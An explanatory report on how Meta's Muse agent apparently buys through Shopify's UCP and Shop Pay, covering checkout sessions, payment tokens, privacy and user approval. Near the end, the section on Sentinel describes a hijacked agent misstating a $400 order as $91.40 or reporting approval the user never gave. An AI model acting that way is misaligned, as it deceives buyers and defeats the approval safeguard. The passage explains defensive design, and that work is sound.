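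The agent must include a link to its own profile in every request. Under UCP (2026), the store fetches this profile unless it already has a saved copy. If the store can't fetch it or doesn't support the agent's version of UCP, the store returns an error and the purchase can't start this way. The store may include a link to its website so the buyer can continue there.

In principle, an agent and a store can deal with each other through these profiles without registering first, but Shopify is stricter. According to Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting*, an agent that has not identified itself can search for products and fill a cart, but it can't create a checkout. An agent that signs its requests cryptographically can create one. To place the order, an agent needs credentials issued by Shopify and a separate permission to complete purchases.

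An agent with those credentials must also send the buyer's IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection, each time it uses a store's cart or checkout tools. Shopify rejects requests without one and does not substitute the address of the agent's own server. Shopify warns in its guide that a request will fail if no buyer is present, such as one sent by a scheduled job. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, so this rule could interfere if a user asked it to buy something overnight.

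### Agreeing on features and payment methods

The store compares the two profiles and keeps the features that appear in both. For example, if the store supports checkout, delivery options and discount codes, and the agent supports checkout, delivery options and order updates, they will use only checkout and delivery options.

They also need a version in common. UCP versions are dates, and Shopify's current documents use 2026-08-25. For each shared feature, the store picks the latest version that both support, and drops the feature if there is none. It then removes any add-on whose main feature is missing, such as delivery options without a checkout or cart. The store includes the resulting list in its responses. If nothing is left, it reports that the two are incompatible.

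Payment methods have their own rules, called payment handlers. Under UCP, the store lists the handlers it accepts, then the agent obtains a payment credential from the wallet and submits it to the store. Shopify lists the handlers for its merchants, so they don't have to write their own entries for Shop Pay.

An agent has to create a checkout before it can be sure that Shop Pay is available for a particular order, even if the store's profile lists it. Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification* tells agents to look for Shop Pay in the store's latest checkout response, because availability depends on the buyer's country, the currency, the contents of the cart and the merchant's settings. The agent should check again after any significant change to the order.

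The list can also be shorter than the one on the store's own checkout page. In Amadon's forum thread *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, the developer of an Indian shopping app reported that two merchants' lists included cards and Google Pay but not Razorpay or Cashfree, the payment companies those merchants used. A Shopify representative confirmed that neither company had a UCP handler.

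### Creating the checkout session

An agent can start with a cart if the buyer is still deciding. The store returns estimated totals for a cart, and Shopify allows more cart requests than checkout requests, so a cart is better for trying out sizes and quantities. When the buyer is ready, the agent converts the cart into a checkout. The items carry over, but the agent has to send any discount codes again, or the buyer could pay full price.

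To create a checkout directly, the agent sends the currency, the quantity and an ID for the exact product variant, such as the blue shoes in size 9. It also sends the buyer's email address or phone number, depending on what the merchant requires.

The store looks up the price from the product ID instead of taking it from the agent, so an agent that misread a price earlier in the chat cannot make the store charge the wrong amount. The agent might still have told the buyer the wrong amount, which is one reason to show the store's figures before payment.

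According to Shopify's *Checkout MCP*, the store replies with a session ID, the items and their prices, the totals so far, and the payment methods it will accept. The reply also contains links to the store's policies, an expiry time, and a status that indicates the agent's next step. If the store doesn't set an expiry time, a UCP session lasts six hours.

The store can return an error instead of creating a checkout session, for instance if all the requested items are out of stock. The agent then has to choose something else or send the buyer to the store's website.

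### Adding the buyer, address and delivery option

The agent next sends an update with the buyer's details and delivery address. The store returns the delivery options for that address, each with an ID, a name and a price. The agent selects an option by sending that option's ID in the `selected_option_id` field.

Each update replaces the whole checkout, so an agent that sends a new address but leaves out the buyer's email deletes the email. Shopify's developer tutorial *Finish checkout with Checkout MCP* avoids this by having the agent read the current session first and copy its contents into the update. The buyer's choices about marketing and data use are an exception, and stay the same if the agent leaves them out.

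The store may reject an address because it lacks a postcode or because the merchant doesn't deliver there. It returns a message that identifies the problem and often the exact field, so the agent can correct a formatting mistake itself or ask the buyer for missing information. A Shopify extension lets the store ask for details that most orders don't need, such as a personal customs code for a parcel to South Korea.

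### Tax and the total

The store may be unable to calculate delivery or tax until it has an address. One of Shopify's sample responses shows a checkout at this stage, with a subtotal and a warning that the shipping address is missing. After the agent supplies the address, the store calculates the rest. In Amazon's guide for merchants who sell through its Alexa+ assistant, which follows the same UCP checkout format, the merchant's system likewise checks the address, calculates delivery and tax, and returns the new totals.

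Here is an invented example. The shoes cost $80.00, standard delivery costs $5.00 and tax is $6.40, so the total is $91.40. The buyer then asks for express delivery at $15.00. The agent sends an update with the new delivery option, and the store returns a total of $101.40. UCP expresses amounts in cents:

| Field | Standard delivery | Express delivery | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `selected_option_id` | `standard` | `express` | Yes |
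| Subtotal | 8000 | 8000 | No |
| Fulfillment (delivery) | 500 | 1500 | Yes |
| Tax | 640 | 640 | No |
| Total | 9140 | 10140 | Yes |

The session ID, shoes and address stay the same. The example assumes that only the shoes are taxed, so the tax line would also change where delivery is taxable. The agent should check that the store still offers Shop Pay, since Shopify says that changing the delivery option or the total can affect whether Shop Pay is available.

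An agent should check that the line items add up to the total before showing them to the buyer, because a store's software could make a mistake. A sample response in Shopify's documentation contains such an error. It lists a sweater at $89.00, delivery at $5.00 and tax at $7.52, but gives the total as $100.52 instead of $101.52.

### When the checkout is ready

The store gives every session one of six statuses:

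| Status | Meaning | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| `incomplete` | Information is missing or wrong | Sends an update to fix it |
| `requires_escalation` | The buyer needs to enter or review something | Sends the buyer to the merchant's page |
| `ready_for_complete` | The store has all the information it needs | Submits payment or sends the buyer to the merchant's page |
| `complete_in_progress` | The store is processing the order | Waits, then reads the session again |
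| `completed` | The store has accepted the order | Shows the buyer the order details |
| `canceled` | The session has expired or is no longer valid | Starts a new one if the buyer still wants the item |

The order for the shoes should reach `ready_for_complete` once the store has the buyer's details, the address and a delivery option, and has calculated the total. The name is a little misleading because the status describes the state of the order, not whether the agent has permission to place it.

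Manil Uppal, the developer who described UCP access as a double opt-in, tried a test order on a live store. The checkout reached `ready_for_complete` with a total of $20.54, made up of $12.99 plus $5.99 for delivery and $1.56 in tax. When he submitted a card payment, the store changed the status to `requires_escalation` and directed him to finish on the merchant's website. The attempt resulted in no charge and no order.

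Shopify's representative confirmed in Amadon's thread that an agent needs both approvals and that the store returns the same error if either is missing. Shopify grants its approval case by case and has no public application process. Merchants can't enable an agent that Shopify hasn't approved.

### Does the buyer have to confirm a new total?

Suppose the buyer approved the order at $91.40 and then switched to express delivery, which raised the total to $101.40. If the purchase is one the buyer confirms individually, the documents effectively require them to confirm the new total.

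Under UCP's *Checkout Capability*, an agent may fill in the checkout but must then hand it to a "trusted and deterministic UI", where the user reviews the details and places the order. Such a UI is a screen with fixed behaviour, not a summary that an AI model writes anew each time. Shopify likewise tells agents to submit payment after the buyer has reviewed the checkout summary and confirmed the order. A buyer who saw only the $91.40 version has not reviewed the order the agent is about to place.

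When a buyer confirms a single purchase in Shop Pay, the resulting credential is tied to that checkout. Before the merchant charges the buyer, Shop Pay compares the currency, destination, total and payment method with what the buyer confirmed. It refuses a checkout that the confirmation doesn't cover, so an approval for $91.40 should not pay for an order of $101.40.

If the buyer has given the agent a spending budget in Shop, Shopify lets the agent pay without further approval up to the amount remaining. With $95 left, the budget would cover the order with standard delivery but not with express delivery. With $150 left, it would cover the order with either delivery option.

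Shopify's *Shop CLI Skill*, a set of instructions for personal agents that people connect to Shop themselves, is less clear. It tells the agent to confirm the price, delivery method and total with the buyer before every purchase, including one from a budget. But it also tells the agent to offer the budget as a way to complete checkouts "without asking each time", so an agent could reasonably do either. The budget limit is the firmer protection because the buyer sets it in the Shop app, outside the agent.

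UCP makes its own exception for stores and agents that support the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed authorisations tied to the exact contents of a checkout. Switching to express delivery would need a new authorisation, but an agent could issue one within limits the buyer had set in advance, so the buyer might not have to press a button again.

Meta says Muse checks with the user before buying, which would apply whatever Shop Pay itself requires.

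### Submitting payment and receiving the order

To place the order, the agent sends the session ID, the chosen payment method and a unique key that guards against duplicates. With Shop Pay, the payment data usually contains a Shop token rather than card details. If the buyer has linked their Shop account, the agent can instead send the ID of a saved payment method, and the merchant's system looks up the rest. The merchant's system then charges the buyer through Shop Pay.

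If the payment fails, the store reports this in its response, and the agent can ask the buyer for another method. For personal agents that pay from a budget, Shopify's *Using Shop with personal AI agents* explains that Shop tries the last card the buyer used and then their other saved cards. The checkout fails only if every card fails, so the buyer may pay with a card they did not expect.

The buyer's bank may also check that the buyer is the one paying. This check, called 3-D Secure, often uses a code or a banking app. If the agent has declared that it can handle this step, the store sets the status to `complete_in_progress` and returns a link to the check. Otherwise, the buyer has to go to the merchant's page.

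While the order is in progress, the agent can read the session but can't change it or submit a new payment, so a buyer who changes their mind about express delivery can no longer change it through the agent. The agent also can't yet tell the buyer that the purchase has gone through, because `complete_in_progress` means the store has accepted the request but has not created a confirmed order.

Once the order exists, the status becomes `completed` and the response includes an order number and a link to the order page. UCP also requires the merchant to email a confirmation, which lets the buyer check that the agent bought the shoes.

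The checkout can no longer be changed. Delivery updates and refunds go into a separate order record, which Shopify lets an agent read only if it has another permission, so an agent could buy the shoes but be unable to tell the buyer where they are.

### Preventing duplicate orders

If the connection drops just after the agent submits payment, the agent may be unable to determine whether the store received the request. If it submits the payment again, the buyer could end up with two orders and two charges.

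The unique key, called an idempotency key, prevents this. If the store receives the same request with the same key, it returns the earlier result and doesn't charge the buyer again. If the key is the same but the contents are different, UCP treats the request as an error.

Under UCP, the agent should read the session before resending the payment, since an order that went through will appear there. If the session doesn't show whether the order went through, the agent may send the identical request with the original key. A new attempt, such as one with a different card after a decline, needs a new key.

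A developer who copies Shopify's tutorial code can easily get this wrong, because the code generates a new key every time it runs the function that submits payment. Running the function again after a lost connection would send a different key. Before submitting payment, the function checks that the session is still `ready_for_complete`, which should catch most duplicates, but it could miss a first request that had not yet reached the store.

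The key also has no effect if the agent starts a second checkout for the same shoes, because the store would treat it as a new purchase. Shopify reduces this risk for agents that start with a cart, because converting the same cart twice returns the existing unfinished checkout. As another safeguard, some Shop tokens work only once and for one checkout.

### Passing the buyer to the merchant's page

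The store's responses normally include a link called `continue_url`, which opens the checkout on the merchant's website with the items and details already filled in. They must include it when the status is `requires_escalation`. The buyer can then finish the purchase without searching for the shoes again.

Most agents on Shopify finish an order this way, according to the company's tutorial, because most do not have permission to submit payment themselves. Even an agent with permission may need the link, for instance when a bank requires an extra check.

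UCP gives an example with three problems: a badly formatted phone number, a delivery slot the buyer has to choose, and a rule that orders over $500 need extra checks. The agent should correct the phone number first and then send the buyer to the merchant's page for the other two, so the buyer doesn't have to fix something the agent could have handled.

The link gives access to the buyer's checkout, so Shopify tells agents to share it only with the buyer and to keep it out of their logs. It may lead to the store's own domain, a Shopify domain or Shop Pay's, so an unfamiliar address alone is not a sign of fraud. Agents must check that the link uses a secure connection.

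The instructions for personal agents forbid them to switch to a browser to get around an error in the agent checkout. Muse can fill in forms in a browser, but Meta has not said whether it does so when a Shopify checkout fails. If Muse users receive the merchant's link, they may still be able to pay with Shop Pay there, but the purchase would take place outside Muse.

### Checkout with and without Shop sign-in

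An agent authenticates with Shopify separately from any sign-in by the buyer. With the right credentials, it can create a checkout for a buyer who has not signed in to Shop, using an email and address provided in the chat. The buyer can then pay through the merchant's link, or confirm the payment in the agent's app if its checkout screen has Shop Pay built in.

Signing in saves the buyer from typing most of this. Once the buyer has linked their Shop account and given permission, the store can return their saved address and payment methods with the checkout. Shopify can also apply any automatic discounts. In the example, the agent would only have to ask the buyer to confirm the usual address for the shoes and choose a delivery option.

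The difference is larger for personal agents that people connect to Shop themselves, because these agents need a sign-in to build a checkout and get delivery prices.

Even after a buyer signs in, a personal agent by default only prepares the checkout, and the buyer pays through a link. The buyer has to turn on a separate setting and choose a budget before the agent can pay on its own. The agent also needs separate permission from Shopify to complete a checkout. One developer in Amadon's thread could create and update checkouts for signed-in buyers, but Shopify's system rejected his request for permission to complete them.

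It is not known whether Muse asks users to sign in to Shop or has them confirm each payment in a Shop Pay window, and the documents support both.

### Why two merchants need two checkouts

Each checkout session belongs to one store, which sets the prices, calculates delivery and tax, and remains responsible for the sale. A buyer who adds socks from a different store therefore needs a second checkout, and would get two totals, two order numbers and possibly two delivery charges.

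One order may succeed while the other fails. An agent can reduce this risk by getting both checkouts to `ready_for_complete` before it pays for either, though a payment could still fail.

A buyer ordering from more than one merchant may only have to confirm once, because Shop Pay's built-in payment screen can show several checkouts together and return a separate token for each. This could feel like one purchase, although each merchant receives its own order and takes its own payment.

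Developers of apps that sell many brands would like one checkout to cover several stores. The shopping app STAASH asked Shopify's forum whether this was possible in *Multi-merchant cart/checkout in UCP*, having found only examples that assumed a single merchant. Shopify has advertised a Universal Cart that would hold items from any merchant, with a waitlist for early access. This would make shopping across stores easier but would not necessarily combine the orders.

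## What payment and identity details Shop Pay handles

Shop Pay keeps on file the name, address and payment details a store needs for a sale, and can supply them to the store without giving an AI agent the buyer's card number. The agent and the company that runs it may still learn a good deal about the buyer.

Shopify documents what a Shop account contains and how agents in general connect to one. Meta documents how Muse stores credentials (the passwords and tokens that give access to a person's accounts). Neither company has described how Muse handles a Shop account, so the description of that here is inferred.

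### What a Shop account holds

A buyer who signs up for Shop Pay must provide contact information and link a valid payment method that they legally own. Shopify's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026) also set a minimum age of 18 or the age of majority in the buyer's country. A parent can let a child use the parent's account but is responsible for what the child does there. These rules limit who can pay with Shop Pay, regardless of any age rule Meta applies to Muse.

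The wallet can store up to 10 credit cards and 20 delivery addresses, according to Shopify's *Edit your Shop Pay shipping addresses and payment methods*. A buyer can also pay in instalments or with Shop Cash, Shopify's rewards credit. Another company, Affirm, decides whether the buyer is eligible for instalments and sets the repayment terms.

The account also stores the buyer's name, email address, phone number and order history. The history can include orders from shops that don't use Shopify, because buyers can connect a Gmail or Outlook inbox and let Shop find orders in their receipts. Under Shopify's *Consumer Privacy Policy* (2026), the company does not use information from those emails for advertising or marketing.

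Besides the details buyers enter themselves, Shopify records their searches, the stores they visit and the products they view or put in a cart. On merchants' sites, it does this even when the buyer is not logged in to Shop. It also records IP addresses, which can show a person's general location. Buying through an agent doesn't necessarily hide that location, because the agent has to pass on the buyer's IP address.

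Under the policy, Shopify keeps personal data for as long as it has "an ongoing business need", which includes preventing fraud and meeting tax rules, with no fixed time limit. Users can ask in the app to have their accounts deleted, though the law may require Shopify to keep some transaction records.

A single purchase can also create data covered by two privacy policies. Shopify processes the order on the merchant's behalf, under the merchant's policy, but runs the buyer's Shop account under its own. Shopify's *Data Processing Addendum*, its data agreement with merchants, excludes customer data that Shopify receives through Shop and Shop Pay. In its general privacy policy, updated in July 2026, Shopify tells people to contact the merchant about data it handles for that merchant. Someone who wants all data about a purchase deleted may therefore have to ask both the merchant and Shopify.

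### How the buyer signs in

At an ordinary Shop Pay checkout, buyers usually verify their account by entering a short code that Shop sends to their phone or email, which shows that they control that phone or inbox.

When buyers use an agent, they sign in on a page run by Shop. If they connect a personal agent to Shop themselves, the agent sends them a link, which they open in their own browser to verify the connection. The agent then stays signed in until its access expires. It doesn't need the buyer's password, which Shopify's terms forbid users to share.

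Muse might also be able to sign in by opening a store's checkout in its own browser and using a saved login. This would be difficult to do within Shopify's terms, which allow an agent to use Shop Pay only with Shopify's written authorisation. The agent must also identify itself in every web request, and must not imitate human behaviour or complete tests designed to keep software out. The partnership suggests that Meta has some form of authorisation, but it is unknown whether this covers Muse's browser.

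### Connecting a Shop account to an agent

Shopify's *Create a buyer-linked token* explains how a company can connect its agent to a buyer's Shop account. The method uses OAuth, a common standard for giving one service limited access to an account at another without sharing the password.

1. The agent's service sends the buyer to Shop's sign-in page with a list of the permissions it wants, such as searching the catalog or managing checkouts.
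2. If the buyer approves, Shop returns a code, which the service exchanges for an access token. In Shopify's example, this token lasts an hour.
3. The service exchanges the access token for a grant that it can use only with Shopify's catalog or with one named store. The grant works once and expires after 60 seconds.
4. The service exchanges the grant for a buyer-linked token, which identifies both the agent and the signed-in buyer. It lasts 60 minutes.

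When the buyer-linked token expires, the service has to get a new one from the buyer's Shop session. Short token lifetimes limit what a thief could do with a stolen token. Each grant is also tied to one store, so it can't be used at another.

A buyer-linked token identifies the shopper, and a Shop token represents their payment method. An agent can have a buyer-linked token without permission to spend anything.

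According to Shopify's *Manage your connected accounts*, when someone signs in to Shop from a Shopify store inside a Meta app, Meta stores a secure token linked to their Shop account. The token keeps them signed in, so they don't have to verify their identity each time.

Shopify gives Instagram and Facebook as examples but does not mention Muse. Meta might require a new sign-in for Muse, or it might use the same connection, in which case someone who had already signed in on Instagram might not have to do so again. Shopify doesn't say how long Meta's token lasts or whether it allows anything beyond keeping the person signed in.

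### What a connected agent can read

A personal agent connected to Shop can read the buyer's default delivery address and the name, email address and phone number in their profile. It can also see any spending limit the buyer has set for it and get search results based on the buyer's preferences.

Shopify also gives personal agents the buyer's order information so they can track parcels, answer questions about returns and reorder products. This can include orders from other retailers if Shop found the receipts in a connected inbox. An agent connected to buy running shoes could therefore learn what the buyer bought elsewhere, which it doesn't need to know to place the order.

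An agent that connects to stores directly through UCP and has permission to read orders can read only the orders placed through that agent. With Shop MCP, an agent can search all the orders Shop tracks once the buyer signs in. Muse's access to a buyer's past purchases may therefore depend on which connection Meta chose, and Meta has not disclosed its choice.

The two companies' rules on AI training could also conflict. Shopify's terms prohibit agents from using data from its consumer services to train or improve AI models. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions with Muse used for training, which implies that it may otherwise use them. If Muse looked up an old order in Shop and mentioned it in the chat, that message would contain Shop data and be part of an interaction with Muse. The public terms don't resolve this, though a private agreement between Meta and Shopify might.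 Users who don't want Meta to train on such messages can opt out.

### Disconnecting the account

To remove a Meta connection, the user opens the Shop app, taps the account icon, chooses Connections, selects the Meta account and taps "Disconnect account". Shopify says this logs the user out of future Shop sessions in Meta's apps. Connections also lists personal agents, and the user can withdraw an agent's permission to pay there without disconnecting it. If Muse has its own Shop connection, it may appear in the same place, though Shopify has not confirmed this.

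Meta says people can also disconnect a service from Muse or change its access at any time. It is sensible to disconnect through both companies, because neither explains how disconnecting through one affects the connection with the other.

Disconnecting probably doesn't erase what an agent has already read. An address or past order could remain in Muse's memory, so the user may need to tell Muse to "forget" those details, which Meta allows. Shopify doesn't say whether disconnecting cancels tokens it has already issued. If disconnecting doesn't cancel them, a buyer-linked token could keep working for up to an hour.

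### How a platform obtains a Shop token

The Shop Pay payment handler gives a platform, such as an AI agent or shopping app, two ways to obtain a Shop token.

The platform can embed a component called the Shop Pay Element in its own checkout screen. The buyer confirms the purchase in the component, which returns a token for that checkout. Shopify says the platform's credential for the component identifies only the platform's application and contains nothing about the buyer.

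The platform can instead ask the buyer to link their Shop account once. It can then pay by sending only the ID of a saved payment method, without a token.

| | Shop Pay Element | Linked account |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer does | Confirms the purchase in Shop Pay | Links the account once, then approves purchases or sets a budget |
| What limits the token | One checkout | One buyer and one platform |
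| Number of uses | One | Can be more than one |
| How long it lasts | Limited, but Shopify gives no figure | Limited, but Shopify gives no figure |

A reusable token is riskier if someone steals it, so Shopify accepts it only with a current access token for the same buyer. A thief would therefore need both tokens. Platforms must not use a buyer's access token for anyone else.

Shopify tells developers only to use the Element's tokens "promptly", which could mean minutes or days. The difference would matter if a buyer approved a purchase in the evening and the agent submitted it the next morning. Shopify also publishes no limit on how many times a platform can use a reusable token.

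Either method could work for Muse. The Element suits an app that shows a confirmation screen for each purchase. A linked account might be easier to use in WhatsApp, where Meta has less freedom to add a payment screen to the chat.

### How the merchant turns the token into a charge

Once the platform submits the order, the merchant's system checks that the payment uses a Shop Pay handler it has set up. It then sends the token to Shop Pay's payment service, which charges the buyer's chosen payment method unless the buyer must first complete a bank verification step.

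Shopify sets up the handler for its own merchants, but a merchant on another store platform has to register for Shop Pay and get an ID.

The platform may send the token to the store, but the store never includes it in a response. A platform that saves the store's responses will therefore not accidentally save a working token with them.

Under UCP, a wallet issues payment tokens so that platforms don't have to handle raw card data. The merchant presumably doesn't need the full card number either, because it can redeem the token with Shop Pay. Shopify's specification doesn't identify the processor that contacts the card network or list the card details the merchant can see afterwards.

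The handler can also pay merchants that don't accept Shop Pay. In that case, Shop Pay creates another kind of payment credential from the buyer's wallet, and the merchant processes it through its own payment provider. Shopify's specification doesn't state which types of credential Shop Pay can create or how much of each an agent can read. This is unlikely to affect Muse at first, because the announced partnership covers stores that run on Shopify.

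Stripe's Link can give Muse a single-use card number that works at ordinary card checkouts, but only for the approved purchase. A Shop token works only with merchants that can redeem it through Shop Pay, and a token from a linked account may be reusable.

### Who can see what

The table shows who is likely to see each detail when someone uses Muse to place a Shop Pay order. "Muse" means the agent on the user's virtual machine, and "Meta" means the company's systems outside that machine. Shopify's rules cover agents in general, so any conclusions about Muse drawn from them are inferences.

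| Detail | Muse | Meta | Shopify | Merchant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | No (documented) | No (inferred) | Yes (documented) | No (inferred) |
| Name and address | Yes (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) |
| Items bought | Yes (inferred) | Probably (inferred) | Yes (documented) | Yes (documented) |
| Order history | Unknown | Unknown | Yes (documented) | Its own orders (documented) |
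| Conversation with Muse | Yes (documented) | At least part (inferred) | Search terms at most (inferred) | Probably not (inferred) |

The Meta column is the least certain. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), by Meta vice-president Tarek Sheasha, describes the virtual machine as the main record of everything a user puts into Muse. But it also says that Muse sends "limited data" out of the virtual machine for inference (running the AI model) and telemetry (reporting on how the software is working).

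The model has to receive a message to answer it, so at least part of the conversation must leave the virtual machine. If the model also prepares the order, the name, address and items probably leave too. How long Meta keeps these details is unclear from the general description of "limited data".

Other evidence suggests that Meta learns something about purchases. Zuckerberg told analysts the average purchase size, so Meta must have received the amounts, or at least a total, from Muse or from a payment partner such as Stripe. Meta would also need some record of which businesses made sales to charge its planned fee on completed sales. It could do both without knowing which person bought which item.

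The merchant's access to order history is also less clear than the table suggests. A shop has records of its own sales. Under its consumer privacy policy, Shopify also gives merchants personal data about a buyer's "interactions on Shop" when the buyer interacts with them there. The policy doesn't make clear whether this data could include purchases from other shops.

### Can Muse see payment methods?

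Meta says Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods because they are stored in a separate part of the virtual machine. Sheasha also writes that the agent "doesn't see real credentials".

Shop Pay makes it easier to believe that the agent never sees the user's card number. When users save a card in Muse's own storage, they depend on Meta to keep the number from the agent. With Shop Pay, the number stays with Shopify, and an agent that follows the published rules never receives it. A mistake in Muse's storage could then expose a token, but not the card number.

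"Payment methods" covers more than card numbers, however. When a buyer links a Shop account, the store's response to the platform can include a description of each saved card. Shopify's example describes a Visa card issued by Chase, ending in 1314 and expiring in January 2027, which the buyer has nicknamed "Travel card". If the card has a spending budget, the platform can also see how much is left.

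A buyer with three cards needs to know which one they are using to buy the shoes, and a label such as "Travel card" is more helpful than a token. But if Muse receives the same response, it has some information about the buyer's payment methods, even without a full card number.

Meta could prevent this by having a separate program receive the card description and display it on the approval screen. It is not known whether Muse works this way. Meta made its claim when Shop Pay was still "coming soon", and Sheasha says that his article covers the system at launch, so neither is direct evidence of how Muse handles Shop Pay.

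Shopify's help page makes a similarly broad promise about personal agents, saying that an agent "can't access your payment details, such as credit card information". But Shopify's payment handler sends platforms the card's last four digits and expiry date. The help page may describe a more restricted connection, or Shopify may mean only the details someone would need to use the card elsewhere. Either way, buyers can safely conclude that the full card number should stay hidden, but they have no assurance that an agent won't learn which bank they use.

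The claim also covers only what Muse can see. An agent authorised to spend a buyer's money can do so without seeing the card number, so hiding the number does not prevent unwanted purchases.

### Can purchases reach Meta's advertising systems?

Meta says Muse does not share "a person's conversations or the data in their VM" (virtual machine) with Meta's ad systems. If Meta keeps this promise, telling Muse about a sore knee should not lead to adverts for knee supports on Instagram.

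The promise is stricter than Meta's practice elsewhere. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook expanded its use of data from AI at Meta. Facebook also widened its collection of information about people's use of other companies' products, online and in person. Muse users therefore depend on Meta treating Muse as an exception. The promise comes from a launch announcement, which gives them weaker assurance than detailed privacy terms would.

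Meta also has a strong financial reason to want the data. PPC Land notes that the company made $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, and that Muse could give it unusually good information about what people intend to buy. This doesn't show that Meta is breaking its promise, but it makes the exact wording of that promise important.

The wording covers information that Muse sends from the conversation or the virtual machine. It does not mention information about the same purchase that Meta gets from other sources, such as the merchant. After the buyer orders the shoes, the shop has its own record of the sale, which includes the buyer's email address. Many merchants report sales to Meta to measure their advertising, and an email address can help Meta match a sale to a Facebook or Instagram account.

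Read literally, the promise does not cover purchase data that merchants themselves report to Meta. Meta could use that data for advertising and still truthfully say that Muse had shared nothing. No documentation shows whether merchants report Shop Pay orders from Muse this way.

For shopping connections other than Shop Pay, Meta's *Shop with external businesses by connecting your accounts to Facebook or Instagram* explains that people can connect accounts from certain businesses to make shopping from adverts easier. Connecting an account may create an exception to the person's "Activity from other businesses" setting. Meta may then use what those businesses report, including purchases in physical shops, to choose adverts for that person.

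Someone who had restricted this use of their data could therefore loosen the restriction by connecting an account. The page covers Facebook and Instagram, and there is no evidence that connecting Shop to Muse has the same effect. But if Meta uses one Shop connection across all its apps, users would need to know whether the exception also applies when they connect through Muse.

Meta might also get purchase information from Shopify, whose consumer privacy policy allows it to give advertising companies information about how people use its services and deal with its merchants. The policy doesn't name those companies, so it isn't evidence that Shopify sends Meta information about Muse purchases. Buyers can opt out of this sharing through Shopify's privacy portal.

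All this makes the promise hard to test from outside. Suppose the buyer sees an advert for running socks on Instagram the day after ordering the shoes. Muse could have leaked the order, the merchant could have reported it, or the buyer could have looked at running gear in another app. A convincing test would need an order whose details reached Meta only through Muse, but the merchant also has the details of any real purchase.

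Meta could settle much of this by saying whether it uses merchants' reports of Muse purchases for advertising. Until it does, cautious users can opt out of Shopify's advertising sharing and check which businesses they have connected in Meta's Accounts Center. These steps may not stop a merchant from sending its own sales records to Meta.

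## How the user approves a purchase and what protects it

Muse has to get the user's approval before it buys anything, as Meta has said since launch. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), based on the pages Meta published for the British launch on 24 November, adds that each purchase needs a separate approval, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method.

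GeekRadar also writes, in the present tense, that shoppers can use their saved Shop Pay details on sites that support Shop Pay. This came almost eight weeks after Kitson said the feature was coming "soon" and is the best sign so far that it has arrived, though GeekRadar doesn't describe a completed order.

The approval rule is documented for Muse, but how it would work in a Shop Pay checkout is inferred from what Shopify and UCP publish for agents in general.

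### From Muse's decision to the user's answer

Suppose Muse has prepared the order for the running shoes, at $91.40 with standard delivery. Like everything Muse sends to the internet, the order has to pass through Sentinel, a separate program on the same virtual machine. Axios reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user.

Sentinel first checks whether an existing permission covers the action. If none does, it shows the user a notification asking them to approve the action, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). A user who has let Muse browse a store would therefore not have to approve every page it opens there, but that permission would not cover a purchase.

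Muse can't override Sentinel. Sheasha explains that the agent runs in an isolated part of the virtual machine, which Meta calls a cell, and that the security programs run outside it. Even if Muse had full administrator rights inside the cell, it would have only an ordinary user's rights on the rest of the machine.

Meta designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack, which is a good reason for Sentinel to ask the user for approval directly. If Muse wrote the request, a tricked agent could describe a $400 order as a $91.40 one. If Muse also relayed the answer, it could report a "yes" that the user never gave. Asking the user directly prevents a false "yes", but it prevents a misstated order only if Sentinel takes the details from the order itself and not from Muse's description.

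Sentinel could also make mistakes. Meta calls it an "agent", which suggests that an AI model makes at least some of its decisions. A model can handle unfamiliar requests better than fixed rules can, but it is also easier to fool.

### What the user should check

With Link, the user approves a total. A Shop Pay checkout summary could also show the items and delivery option, which the store supplies.

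GeekRadar recommends checking the item, the seller and the promised arrival date as well as the total, while the user can still fix a mistake by editing the basket. The total can look right even when the shoe size is wrong. The delivery address is also worth checking, since a wallet may still have an old one saved.

Muse can work while the app is closed, so the user may not see the approval request until after the checkout session has expired. Muse would then have to create a new checkout, and should ask for approval again if the total had changed.

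The approval also comes fairly late, because the store will often need the buyer's address to calculate the final total. A buyer who then declines the order avoids the charge, but the store already has their address. Meta's general description doesn't specify how Sentinel handles this. Sentinel may require the user's approval before Muse sends an address, or it may treat sending it as part of a shopping task the user has already authorised.

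### Using credentials without seeing them

Once the user approves a purchase, Muse has to pay with details it is not supposed to see. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that Muse keeps the real credentials in encrypted storage and uses surrogate tokens in their place. Muse can use a token to pay, but the token doesn't reveal the credentials.

Sheasha's diagram shows the credential services outside the cell. The likely sequence is that Muse prepares a request containing the surrogate, Sentinel approves it, and a service outside the cell inserts the real credential before the request leaves the machine. The same protection covers passwords the user types into Muse's browser, which Meta says also go into secure storage.

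With Shop Pay, the real credential might be a Shop token rather than a card number.

### The activity log and browser controls

Muse keeps what Meta calls a complete audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do. GeekRadar says the log also records permissions. A user who finds an unexpected order could check whether they approved it and whether any permissions are broader than they intended.

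The merchant's confirmation email is a useful second record because it doesn't come from Meta. If the log shows size 9 and the email shows size 8, something went wrong between Muse and the store. If an email arrives for an order that isn't in the log, someone else may have access to the user's Shop account.

Users can also watch Muse's browser session, take over the browser or stop the task. These controls are most useful when Muse is filling in a web form. In a structured checkout, Muse and the store exchange messages, so there may be no page to watch. The user would then depend more on the approval request, so it matters more that the request shows the whole order.

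### Standing permissions and too many requests

Muse requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the user has already authorised them. A permission can apply to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Muse doesn't ask about every small step because that would be tiresome and could also be less safe. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve too much may start approving reflexively.

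Meta's launch statement says Muse checks with the user before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, but the two seem to work somewhat differently. The statement also says users can choose to let Muse send email on their behalf, which sounds like a standing permission. The rule GeekRadar reports doesn't allow a standing permission for purchases, at least in Britain. The same rule probably applies to American users, since the launch statement there also promises a check before purchases, though in less explicit wording.

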